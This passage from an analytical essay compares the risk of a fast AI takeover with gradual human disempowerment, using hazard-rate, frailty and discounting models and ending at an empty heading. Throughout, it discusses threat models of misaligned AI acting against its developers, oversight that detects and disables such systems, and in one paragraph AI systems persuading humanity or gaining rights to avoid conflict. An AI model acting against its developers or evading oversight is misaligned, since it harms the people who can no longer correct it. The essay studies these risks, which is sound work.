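The two threats are probably linked. For example, slowing AI development could make a takeover less likely while giving the slow threat more time to build up.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the fast side of this trade-off in a group of papers from November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk is the danger of having AI of a given capability in the world. It builds up month by month, because a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. Step risk is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Slowing development therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

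The hazard rate in Gan's model is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−A)

F is the capability of the best model, and v is the speed at which it rises. The state hazard h(F) is a monthly rate. The step hazard k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by v gives a monthly rate. A is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to A halves the hazard in every later month. During a pause v is zero, so step hazard stops, but the existing models still pose a state hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that this hazard falls as safety knowledge grows.

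If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would usually increase the risk of a takeover. Suppose the chance of a takeover at full speed is 75 per cent, a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and half of that hazard is state hazard. Developing at half the speed throughout would double the state hazard, raising the cumulative hazard to 2.08 and the chance of a takeover to 87.5 per cent. In Gan's calculations, a milder policy that limits the share of computing power used for capability research adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk when safety research is useless. Even then, an early pause can help if computing power keeps growing during it, because the company later moves faster through the most dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk by 4.7 points, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it.

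The last result assumes that step hazard grows only in proportion to speed. If very rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, the rush after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit.

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

The 75 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation published in August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is and offers the number "for the sake of example". In the example, development at full speed takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Outside assessors put the chance of an irreversible takeover in that time at 75 per cent. A government cap on each company's risk would lower this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

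Gan builds a full scenario around these judgements. He splits the hazard equally between state and step and puts three quarters of it in the last three months, when AI is improving its successors fastest. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the 18 months. If it stayed at 1.20, the chance of a takeover within a month would be about 70 per cent.

Gan then works out how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause at the start to bring the risk down to 40 per cent. Each month of research at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Over the year, this would cut the remaining cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, while the pause itself would add 0.02. Because he derives the productivity of research from the 40 per cent target, the scenario gives no independent reason to think safety research works this well. In *Safety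 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), he describes his numbers as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

The same paper shows how much a policy's benefit depends on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same policy cuts it to 14 per cent. The policy removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but it lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second.

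### Delay and the slow threat

Gan's baseline counts hazard only until AI dominates top human experts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a possible reason for stopping there: such an AI, if people still control it, could help align its successors. But gradual disempowerment could be well under way then, or just starting. A full comparison has to include the hazard from disempowerment, which resembles state risk because it builds up for as long as people rely on AI.

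A slowdown could stretch development from one year to ten, as in the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the slow threat has a hazard of 2 per cent a year during the nine extra years, and its later hazard stays the same, the delay adds 0.18 to the slow threat's cumulative hazard. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the fast threat's cumulative hazard by more than 0.18. Cutting the chance of takeover from 75 to 70 per cent would be enough. For someone who puts the initial chance at 16 per cent or lower, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the fast threat entirely.

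The sum changes if societies use the extra years well. For instance, new laws on who controls automated firms could lower the slow hazard for decades afterwards, and the delay might then reduce both threats.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made a similar comparison between superintelligence and every other danger to humanity. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a year's delay would be worthwhile unless the other dangers added more than about one percentage point of risk in that year. By the estimates he uses, natural dangers such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 per cent a year.

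McAleese's threshold is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 2 per cent a year. Raising the chance of surviving superintelligence from 50 to 51 per cent is a relative improvement of 2 per cent, and a yearly hazard of 2 per cent during the wait would cancel it. The invented figure for the slow threat happens to be the same. But McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end the dangers faced while waiting. Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment to follow successful alignment by default, and if he is right, hurrying towards superintelligence would not end the slow threat.

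The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a general argument for faster technological progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) starts with a basic model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. A civilisation passes through each level once, so moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous ones. Stagnation doesn't avoid catastrophe, because a constant hazard, however small, eventually makes it certain. They give the example of returning the world to its state in 1924, when the hazard might have been lower, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. A later version (2025) concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

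The argument concerns state risk. If each new technology is instead a single dangerous experiment, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which accelerating technology can reduce a good chance of survival to zero. In it, danger grows with technology, but protection improves over time at a pace that faster research cannot change. Gradual disempowerment may be closer to this example than to their basic model. Parliaments, courts and schools adapt over years and electoral cycles, and they would have less time to learn how to keep people in charge if AI arrived sooner. If this adaptation is the main protection against the slow threat, slowing technology could reduce the threat's total hazard, even though the exposure lasts longer.

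### How the slow threat can feed the fast one

The slow threat can also affect the fast one. A takeover attempt could be the trigger that Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis requires. A state whose officials no longer understand the systems they depend on might fail to stop an attempt that a well-run state would defeat.

Suppose this erosion starts now and raises the fast hazard by one percentage point a year, from 8 per cent to 13 per cent after five years. The cumulative fast hazard over those five years is then 0.525 instead of 0.4, and the chance of surviving it falls from 67 to 59 per cent. If the slow threat after year 5 is unchanged, the chance of surviving both falls from 37 to 32 per cent.

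Most people would describe preventing the erosion as work on the slow threat, but the 0.125 of hazard it removed would all be from the fast one. That is about a fifth of the slow threat's own cumulative hazard, and the benefit would arrive within five years. An evaluator who multiplied the programme's entire benefit by the survival factor would undervalue it, because the programme also raises that factor.

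Nobody knows how strong this link is. A weakened state might be easier to defeat, but a fast takeover by a superintelligence might succeed against any state, however resilient. The link should be strongest for takeovers that take months and depend on human mistakes.

Economic growth could raise the slow hazard after survival, too. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner discuss a formula in which existential danger rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. They say it could describe side effects of growth, including gradual disempowerment. If danger rose in proportion to consumption, doubling consumption would double the hazard unless safety spending kept up. They worry in particular about an economy run by an AI whose values became fixed before anyone realised that consumption was dangerous. A world that had just brought superintelligence under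 control might grow very fast, and the constant 2 per cent hazard in the examples would then be too low.

### A discount rate that stops

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits, partly because nobody may be around to enjoy them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out how large this effect is when people face both their own deaths and human extinction.

In each period of the model, humanity goes extinct with probability M. If it survives, each person dies with probability m. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of consumption one period ahead by (1 − M)(1 − m), and doesn't care which kind of death they face. Someone who cares equally about their descendants multiplies it by 1 − M if the population is constant, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

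The paradox arises when people learn that extinction is more likely than they thought. Their discount rate rises, so they have less reason to spend now on later benefits, including those of preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner stress that beliefs about M affect behaviour, whatever the true rate is. They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower M, since these bring the discount rate back down. This exception is large, because work on extinction risk aims to lower M. Their model treats M as fixed and includes no decision about how much to spend on reducing it, so the paradox is inferred from the discount rate. It is more convincing as an explanation of why people neglect long-term investments in general than as a reason to neglect prevention.

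For the slow AI threat, the fast hazard acts as a discount rate only while the fast threat lasts. In the example with separate windows, the fast threat reduces benefits in year 5 and year 35 alike to 67 per cent of their value. An analyst who kept discounting at 8 per cent a year until year 35 would count only 6 per cent of the later benefit, undervaluing work on the slow threat elevenfold. Using a high permanent discount rate because a takeover might come soon would be a serious mistake if that danger ends after five years.

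If the fast hazard does not end, the heavy discount on work against the slow threat is correct, and work on the fast threat also loses value. Doubling the fast hazard to 16 per cent a year for five years lowers the chance of surviving both threats from 37 to 25 per cent. Removing a unit of hazard from either threat is then worth a third less, though the fast threat has more hazard left to remove. Danger that persists after both windows close would further reduce the value of both kinds of work, as Thorstad argues more generally in *High risk, low reward*.

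### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured any of these hazards. Gan lists other estimates of the fast threat that are far below the 75 per cent in his scenario. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent for AI catastrophe. The 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39 and the lowest survey median to 0.05. The questions differ in wording and period, but a gap of more than 25 to 1 between cumulative hazards is hard to explain by wording alone. Even fewer estimates exist for the slow threat.

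A funder needs to know how much hazard a year of work removes, as well as how large the hazard is. Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. He finds that a regulator who cannot rule out that research is half as productive as his scenario assumes cannot promise to meet both the limit on monthly risk and the one-year limit on delay. Work on the slow threat has no comparable model. A unit of hazard is worth the same whichever threat it comes from, so the choice between the threats depends on how much hazard a year of work removes from each, which has not been measured.

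Constant hazard rates also leave out much of what might happen. A failed takeover could frighten governments into action and lower every later hazard. Hazards may also differ between possible worlds, so the worlds that survive five years are not typical of those that started. The date when the slow window closes is a guess too. With a slow hazard of 2 per cent a year, extending the window from 30 years to 60 would cut the chance of getting past the slow threat from 55 to 30 per cent.

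The slow threat also fits the model less well because a hazard rate describes an event that happens on a particular day, and gradual disempowerment doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 warning that a slow decline of this kind may take a long time to play out, while near-term choices determine whether it happens. If people lost their last realistic chance of regaining control in year 10 and only noticed in year 30, the hazard would belong in year 10, and work done in year 20 would not reduce it.

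## How survival changes the mix of worlds

Nobody knows how well our world would cope with either threat. Governments and AI companies may be more or less competent than they look, and the competence that helps against a takeover might also help against gradual disempowerment. If so, the worlds that survive the fast threat will tend to be the more competent ones, and they will have a better than average chance of surviving the slow threat. This change in the mix of possible worlds is the selection effect of survival.

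### Careful and reckless worlds

Imagine 100 equally likely worlds, any of which could be ours. Fifty are careful. Each of these has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the fast threat and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of getting past the slow one. The other fifty are reckless, with chances of 40 and 30 per cent. On average, this happens:

| | Worlds at the start | Survive the fast threat | Also get past the slow threat |
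|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Reckless | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 42 |

Careful worlds make up 50 per cent of the total at the start and 69 per cent of the survivors. The average chance of getting past the slow threat is 55 per cent across all 100 worlds and 65 per cent across the survivors (42 out of 65). The average rises because the fast catastrophe removed 30 reckless worlds and only five careful ones, not because any world became safer.

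The chance of surviving both threats is 42 per cent. An analyst who knew only the overall chances of surviving each, 65 per cent for the fast threat and 55 per cent for the slow one, might treat the threats as independent and multiply, which gives 36 per cent. In this example the threats are independent within each kind of world, but they are correlated overall because we don't know which kind we live in.

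The product formula still works if S2 is the chance of getting past the slow threat given survival of the fast one, since 65 per cent of 65 per cent is about 42 per cent. A forecaster's figure for the slow threat therefore depends on the situation they pictured. It should be 55 per cent for today's institutions facing gradual disempowerment with no danger of a takeover beforehand, but 65 per cent for institutions that have just come through that danger.

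### The covariance rule

Suppose a programme would halve the slow risk in every world, from 20 to 10 per cent in careful worlds and from 70 to 35 per cent in reckless ones. Among worlds that survive the fast threat, 4.5 more of the 45 careful ones and 7 more of the 20 reckless ones would also survive the slow threat. The chance of surviving both threats would rise by 11.5 percentage points. The analyst who assumes independence would expect 14.6 points, the average reduction in slow risk (22.5 points) multiplied by the average chance of surviving the fast threat (65 per cent).

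The general rule, with the value of a good outcome set to 1, is

gain = average S1 × average improvement in S2 + covariance of S1 and the improvement

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same worlds. For each world, we multiply S1's deviation from its average by the improvement's deviation from its average, then average the products. In careful worlds, S1 is 25 points above average and the improvement is 12.5 points below. In reckless worlds, the signs are reversed. Both products are −0.25 × 0.125, so the covariance is about −0.031, which lowers the 14.6 points to 11.5.

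S1 and S2 swap places in the rule for work on the fast threat. Halving the fast risk raises S1 by 5 points in careful worlds and 30 points in reckless ones, or 17.5 on average. Multiplying that average by 55 per cent gives an estimate of 9.6 points, but the true gain is 6.5.

Work on either threat is worth less than it would be if the two risks were independent. Halving a risk helps most in reckless worlds, where the risk is large, but those worlds are also the most likely to succumb to the other threat. The covariance is the same in both calculations, so each gain shrinks by 3.1 percentage points. This reduces the value of fast-threat work by 32 per cent and that of slow-threat work by 21 per cent. The proportional loss is larger for fast-threat work because the average fast risk is lower (35 per cent against 45), so halving it would achieve less even if the risks were independent.

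Selection also makes the two kinds of work stronger complements. Halving the slow risk adds 11.5 points if the fast risk is unchanged and 17 points if the fast risk has already been halved. That gain is 48 per cent larger, although the average survival factor has risen by only 27 per cent, because most of the additional survivors are reckless worlds, where work on the slow threat helps most.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

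If we swap the two threats' figures, careful worlds have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the fast threat and a 90 per cent chance of surviving the slow one, while reckless worlds have chances of 30 and 40 per cent. The slow threat is then the smaller one, and slow-threat work loses 32 per cent of its value while fast-threat work loses 21 per cent.

The adjustment can also raise the value of a programme. Suppose a plan for keeping people in charge of automated ministries works only where officials carry it out properly, and raises S2 by 15 points in careful worlds and 5 in reckless ones. Multiplying the averages gives a gain of 6.5 points, but the true gain is about 7.8 because most of the benefit goes to careful worlds, which will probably survive to receive it. If a programme adds the same number of points in every world, its effect has no covariance with survival, and multiplying the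 averages gives the right answer.

Measuring work by the hazard it removes gives a different result again. Taking 0.01 off the cumulative hazard of either threat in every world adds 0.42 percentage points to the chance of surviving both, compared with 0.36 if the threats were independent. Removing a unit of hazard is therefore still worth the same for both threats when worlds differ. Halving the slow risk helps much less evenly, removing 0.12 of cumulative hazard from a careful world and 0.77 from a reckless one. A funder should ask whether a project would remove the same amount of hazard in every world or the same fraction of the risk. Few projects seem likely to do over six times as much in the worlds least inclined to use them.

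Finally, worlds that are good at surviving the fast threat may be bad at surviving the slow one. Kasirzadeh argues that abrupt risks call for central control and accumulating ones for many separate watchdogs. Suppose half of worlds are centralised, with a 90 per cent chance against the fast threat and 30 per cent against the slow one, while the decentralised half have 40 and 80. The survivors of the fast threat are then mostly centralised, and their average chance against the slow threat is 45 per cent instead of 55. The chance of surviving both falls to just under 30 per cent. Halving the slow risk adds 17.8 percentage points to that chance and halving the fast risk adds 12.8, both more than if the two risks were independent. The direction of these effects depends on whether the qualities that prevent a takeover also help afterwards.

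### Average survivors and rescued worlds

Work on the slow threat can help every world that survives the fast one, so its value depends on the mix of all surviving worlds, 69 per cent of which are careful in the original example. Work on the fast threat makes a difference only in the worlds it saves, which are a very different group from the survivors as a whole.

Halving the fast risk rescues 17.5 of the 100 worlds, and 15 of those are reckless. Only 37 per cent of the rescued worlds get past the slow threat, compared with 65 per cent of the original survivors. An analyst who applied the 65 per cent figure to the rescued worlds would credit the programme with 11.3 percentage points instead of 6.5. This mistake is easy to make because 65 per cent is the correct chance of getting past the slow threat for survivors in general, and it gives the right answer for work on the slow threat.

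The same caution applies to Critch's estimates. The figure of 0.23 points per point of S1 holds only if the rescued worlds would do as well as the existing survivors. If they would do worse, his figures favour work on the slow threat by an even wider margin.

Philip Trammell made the general argument in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), an essay on preventing human extinction. He argued that we should care about the value of the future in the worlds where our effort made the difference, and that this value may vary from one danger to another. For example, violence may keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or some anger may always remain and lead to wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful world or a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. Nuclear war is more likely in violent worlds, so preventing it disproportionately saves those.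 In the extreme case, where a violent future would be worse than none, Trammell compares war to a fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn."

One reader objected that much of the risk comes from accidents, and that an accidental war would be little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell accepted that preventing nuclear accidents might therefore be much like deflecting asteroids. Another reader noted that behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so a narrowly avoided war would be better evidence of current habits than of the distant future. A third said they often used this reasoning but were not sure it had ever led them to a useful conclusion.

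For AI, the answer depends on why a takeover would happen. If alignment is just a very hard technical problem, takeover is like the asteroid in that careful and reckless worlds fail at similar rates, and a rescued world has the average 55 per cent chance of surviving the slow threat. If takeover happens mainly because companies cut corners and governments let them, rescued worlds will tend to be reckless ones. A technical fix that works even for a careless company would then save worlds with poor prospects, but it would still be worth having, since a 37 per cent chance of surviving the slow threat is much better than none.

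Making reckless worlds careful avoids the problem. Suppose a reform of AI regulation turned five of the 50 reckless worlds into careful ones. On average, the number of worlds that survive the fast threat would rise by 2.5, and the number that survive both threats would rise by three. The second gain is larger because some of the reformed worlds would have survived the fast threat anyway and then lost control slowly. Replying to a reader, Trammell made a similar point about efforts to widen people's moral concern. If such efforts reduce the risk of extinction only by making people better, the worlds they save will tend to be good ones.

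### Frailty models

Real worlds would not fall neatly into two kinds. Demographers have the same difficulty with people, whose health differs in ways no survey records. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. Each person's frailty, z, is fixed and multiplies a baseline death rate. Someone with a frailty of 2 faces twice the baseline death rate at every age. Frail people tend to die first, so the average frailty of the survivors falls.

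The mathematics is simplest if frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. Let the average frailty at the start be 1, let γ be its variance, and let H be the cumulative hazard of a person with average frailty. Then, as Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, set out,

average frailty of survivors = 1 / (1 + γH)

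share surviving = (1 + γH)^(−1/γ)

We can apply this to worlds by letting one frailty multiply the hazards of both AI threats. We use the cumulative hazards from the example with separate windows, 0.4 for the fast threat and 0.6 for the slow one, and set γ to 1. That is a wide spread, in which a tenth of worlds have about a tenth of the average hazard or less, and one in twenty has three times the average or more. The chance of surviving the fast threat is 1/1.4, or 71 per cent, and the survivors' average frailty is also 0.71. The chance of surviving both threats is 1/2, so a world that survives the fast threat has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the slow one. Without selection by the fast threat, that chance would be 1/1.6, or 62.5 per cent.

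The slow threat has a baseline hazard of 2 per cent a year. Among surviving worlds, the average hazard is 1.4 per cent a year when the slow window opens in year 5 and falls to 1 per cent by year 35, even though no individual world becomes safer during those 30 years.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected everyday cases of this illusion. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may be gradually reforming, but the same pattern could arise from two groups with different risks that never change. In a numerical example, 80 per cent of a population faces a hazard of 6 per cent per period and the rest faces 1 per cent. The overall rate starts at 5 per cent and drops to about 1.4 per cent after 75 periods, as the high-risk group disappears. Similarly, a civilisation that observed several quiet decades after the fast threat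 could not tell from those decades alone whether its institutions were improving.

The worlds lost to a takeover are also frailer than those that remain. Vaupel and colleagues showed that when frailty follows a gamma distribution, people dying at any given moment are on average 1 + γ times as frail as the survivors. If γ is 1, they are twice as frail. In the AI example, a world rescued from a takeover in year 5 would then have a 49 per cent chance of getting past the slow threat, against 70 per cent for the other survivors. The gap between average survivors and rescued worlds therefore doesn't depend on having just two kinds of world.

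Reducing an early danger can make a later one seem to get worse, much as fewer deaths from heart disease may have hidden progress against cancer. In an example by Vaupel and Yashin, doctors halve death rates among the young, and death rates among the old then rise although nobody's health has worsened. Halving the fast risk in the two-world example has the same effect. The average slow risk among worlds that survive the fast threat rises from 35 to 41 per cent, because more of the reckless worlds now survive it. An observer who tracked only this figure might blame the work to prevent takeover, even though that work had raised the chance of surviving both threats.

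Vaupel and colleagues also found that standard methods, which ignore differences in frailty, overestimate how much health and safety measures could raise life expectancy. The same error appears on a small scale in the two-world example, where the estimate is 14.6 points instead of 11.5.

### Uncertain danger and the discount rate

*Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post on the psychology of waiting, points out that using a constant hazard rate as a discount rate assumes we know the rate. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when we don't.

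He assumed that the unknown rate follows an exponential distribution, in which low rates are the most likely and very high ones are increasingly rare. This is the gamma case with γ equal to 1. If the average rate is k, the chance of surviving to time t is

1 / (1 + kt)

and the effective discount rate is k / (1 + kt), which falls over time. The longer we survive, the more likely it is that the rate was low all along. With Sozou's uncertainty around an average of 8 per cent a year, a benefit in year 35 keeps 26 per cent of its value, against 6 per cent if the rate is known to be 8. The effective rate starts at 8 per cent and has dropped to about 2 per cent by year 35. So even someone who thinks the danger of a takeover has no end date should discount later benefits much less heavily than the average hazard suggests, as long as they are unsure how large the danger is.

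The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he considered projects such as slowing climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries. He argued that when the right rate is unknown, we should average the discount factors (the share of its value that a later benefit keeps) instead of the rates. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) illustrates this with rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, all equally likely. The effective rate starts at 2 per cent, falls to about 1.4 per cent after 100 years, and is very close to 1 per cent after 300 years, because by then the discount factors for the higher rates have shrunk almost to nothing and hardly affect the average.

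For interest rates, the result led to a puzzle, since averaging future values instead of present ones seems to favour the highest possible rate. Anchugina and colleagues say a later paper by Gollier and Weitzman resolved it. Hazard rates avoid the puzzle because the discount factor is then the chance of surviving, and our overall chance is the average of the chances in the different scenarios.

Deciding which worlds to target with work on the slow threat requires multiplying each scenario's weight by how much the work would improve it. In the two-world example, reckless worlds are only 31 per cent of the survivors, but they account for 7 of the 11.5 points gained by halving the slow risk. Weitzman inferred that the best long-term policy will tend to suit the low-rate scenario, since that scenario carries the most weight. The same reasoning would favour designing the work for careful worlds,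 but their greater weight alone doesn't justify that.

All these results require lasting differences between worlds, because selection matters only to the extent that whatever got a world through the fast threat is still there when it faces the slow one. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds a case for lower discount rates in the distant future when uncertainty about interest rates is persistent, meaning that a low rate now makes a low rate later more likely. If a world's hazard were redrawn at random each year, surviving one year would be no evidence about the next, and the effective rate would never fall. In the two-world example, suppose successors of random quality replaced every government and AI company after the fast threat. The survivors' chance against the slow threat would return to 55 per cent, and the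 chance of surviving both threats would return to 36 per cent.

### Survivors judging their own luck

Planning from today requires only ordinary conditional probability. The 69 per cent is the probability that ours was a careful world, given that humanity survives. A funder can use it before knowing whether humanity will survive, just as the learner driver can work out what to do if she passes her theory test.

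Survivors would look back on a period without a takeover and ask how dangerous it had been. It isn't obvious that they could treat their survival as evidence of safety, because nobody would have been left to ask if a takeover had killed everyone. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we underestimate dangers such as supervolcanoes because we can observe only histories that humanity survived. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Half of all histories have no eruption, and another 5 per cent have one that humanity survives. Only one in eleven of the histories with observers therefore contains an eruption, and the true probability is 5.5 times that. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based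 on the historical record for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the 5.5 but disagrees with the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that finding few eruptions in the record does not justify inferring a 50 per cent chance, even though someone who already knew the chance was 50 per cent should expect to find few. A long period without a fatal eruption is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

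Suppose people have survived 22 periods, two of which had eruptions. Given that they survived, this record is about 15 times as likely with a one-in-two chance of an eruption per period as with a one-in-eleven chance. This is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. The two comparisons together favour one in eleven, the frequency in the record, by more than 5,000 to one. Thomas describes the mistake of considering only the first comparison as a form of base-rate neglect, in which people look at the latest piece of evidence and forget how probable each hypothesis was before it came in.

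Thomas supports this with a story about two observers. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could have prevented his existence. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's history. Because she could have found a fatal eruption in the record but didn't, she may conclude that the danger was low. Jack knows the same facts about Earth. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on how often volcanoes erupt. He concedes that a full treatment depends on contested views about how people should reason when they don't know who or where they are, so the dispute may not be over. His reply still seems more convincing than the original argument, because the fact that Jack could not have seen different evidence is not in itself a reason to ignore the evidence he has.

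On Thomas's view, survivors of the fast AI threat should reason as Jill would. Careful worlds are 2.25 times as likely to survive it as reckless ones, so survivors should raise the probability that their world is careful from 50 to 69 per cent, the same figure a planner uses today. If they refused to learn from having survived, they would stay at 50 per cent and put their chance of surviving the slow threat at 55 per cent instead of 65. The argument for refusing applies only to takeovers that kill everyone, since people who lost power but stayed alive could observe the loss.

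A factor of 2.25 is weak evidence, and 31 per cent of survivors would still live in reckless worlds. Survivors could learn more by counting failed takeover attempts. In Thomas's model, a record of eruptions that people survived is a good guide to how often eruptions happen. Survivors of several failed takeovers would likewise have reason to think their world more dangerous than one where nobody had found any failed attempts.

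## Whether surviving worlds are better governed or lucky

In the two-world example, careful worlds were assumed to cope better with both threats. In reality, people might survive the fast threat because their governments and companies were competent, or because the danger was smaller than it looked. That kind of luck would not help them against gradual disempowerment. Competence might help, but only if the skills that stop a hostile AI also help people stay in charge of obedient ones.

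### Four routes to survival

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the futures in which AI does not destroy humanity into four kinds. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Extremely powerful AI does arrive in the other two kinds. In alignment, its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, and in oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

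The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection, of which only one has to hold. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. With four layers that each fail half the time, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent.

The same numbers also indicate what kind of world the survivors would live in. The rows below are for three imaginary forecasters from the paper. One gives every layer an even chance, one trusts alignment most, and one trusts a ban most.

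| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Faith in alignment | 10% | 18% | 36% | 14% | 22% |
| Faith in a ban | 5% | 29% | 13% | 5% | 48% |

If each layer has an even chance of holding, more than half of the surviving worlds survive because the science was too hard. But the table lists each world only under the first layer that holds, and the technical plateau comes first. Some of those worlds would have banned dangerous AI if it had been possible to build, while others would have built it and died, and their survival doesn't show which kind they are.

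Cappelen and colleagues also count more futures as survival than a comparison with the slow threat should. They include futures where AI holds political control but leaves people free in their private lives, and one where humans live in a kind of wildlife refuge. People in those futures could no longer shape what follows, so part of the alignment column should be counted with the takeovers. In another way, their standard is stricter than the comparison needs, because they ask what would protect humanity for thousands of years, and a ban that lasted only 20 years might still get people past the fast threat.

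### What each route leaves behind

Of the ways to survive the fast threat, a technical plateau would change institutions the least, because nobody would have had to agree on anything. The survivors would have roughly the institutions we have now. Their slow threat might be milder, depending on where progress stopped. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI can do most people's jobs, and taking over the world probably requires more ability than that. If progress did plateau, Cappelen and colleagues would direct safety research towards less dramatic harms, including misinformation and the weakening of human abilities. Such research is close to work on the slow threat.

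This route looks unlikely at the moment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the skills AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A ban would directly help against the slow threat if it covered the systems that replace workers and officials. The mildest version would forbid only AI more powerful than today's, so firms and ministries could still adopt existing models. The most radical version would outlaw programming languages. Governments might enforce a ban through treaties like those on chemical weapons, by monitoring specialised chips, or with help from a taboo like the one against human cloning. Survivors would then have inspectors, a working agreement between rival powers and a public that took AI seriously.

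Whether a ban is evidence of good governance depends largely on how it came about. Governments might conclude after long debate that further development was wrong, as they eventually did with slavery. But rulers might also ban more powerful AI because it threatened an order that suited them. Their subjects would be safer from a takeover but would have less of the influence that gradual disempowerment threatens. AI systems might also persuade humanity to stop, which would be poor evidence of human judgement.

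Accidents could also lead to a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors harder to build. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to have this effect if it is large, clearly caused by AI and hard to prevent next time with a small adjustment. Gradual disempowerment may never cause such an accident. In this respect it is more like air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year but has not led to a comparable ban. A public that had learned to act in response to disasters might therefore fail to act against gradual disempowerment.

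If humanity survives because AI systems are aligned, it may have built almost no new institutions. Survival requires only that the systems have no interest in destroying humanity, and a company might achieve that without any government's help. Such systems might or might not help people keep their influence. Drawing on this scenario, Cappelen and colleagues suggest treating AI systems as partners and extending rights to them, so that the systems have less reason to fight. That could even make the slow threat worse if the rights included owning property, because the systems could then accumulate wealth and influence lawfully.

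A world that survived the fast threat through oversight would have monitoring tools, trained inspectors and practice in shutting systems down. However, these would be designed to catch AI systems that plan to destroy humanity. In gradual disempowerment, every system may be doing what its owner asked, in which case even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. The inspectors would need a different task, such as tracking which decisions officials could still reverse.

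An oversight agency that can switch off any AI in the country has power over every bank, factory and army that relies on AI. Kasirzadeh recommends this sort of strong central control to guard against abrupt risks. It could prevent a takeover by machines and still leave most people with little say.

Suppose the chance of getting past the slow threat is 80 per cent after a technical plateau, 60 per cent after a ban and 40 per cent after alignment or oversight. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the route matters. The survivors' average chance is then 67 per cent for the forecaster with even chances, 50 per cent for the one who trusts alignment and 55 per cent for the one who trusts a ban. The forecaster who trusts a ban is far more pessimistic about the fast threat than the one who trusts alignment, but should be slightly more hopeful about the survivors.

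### Success without dignity

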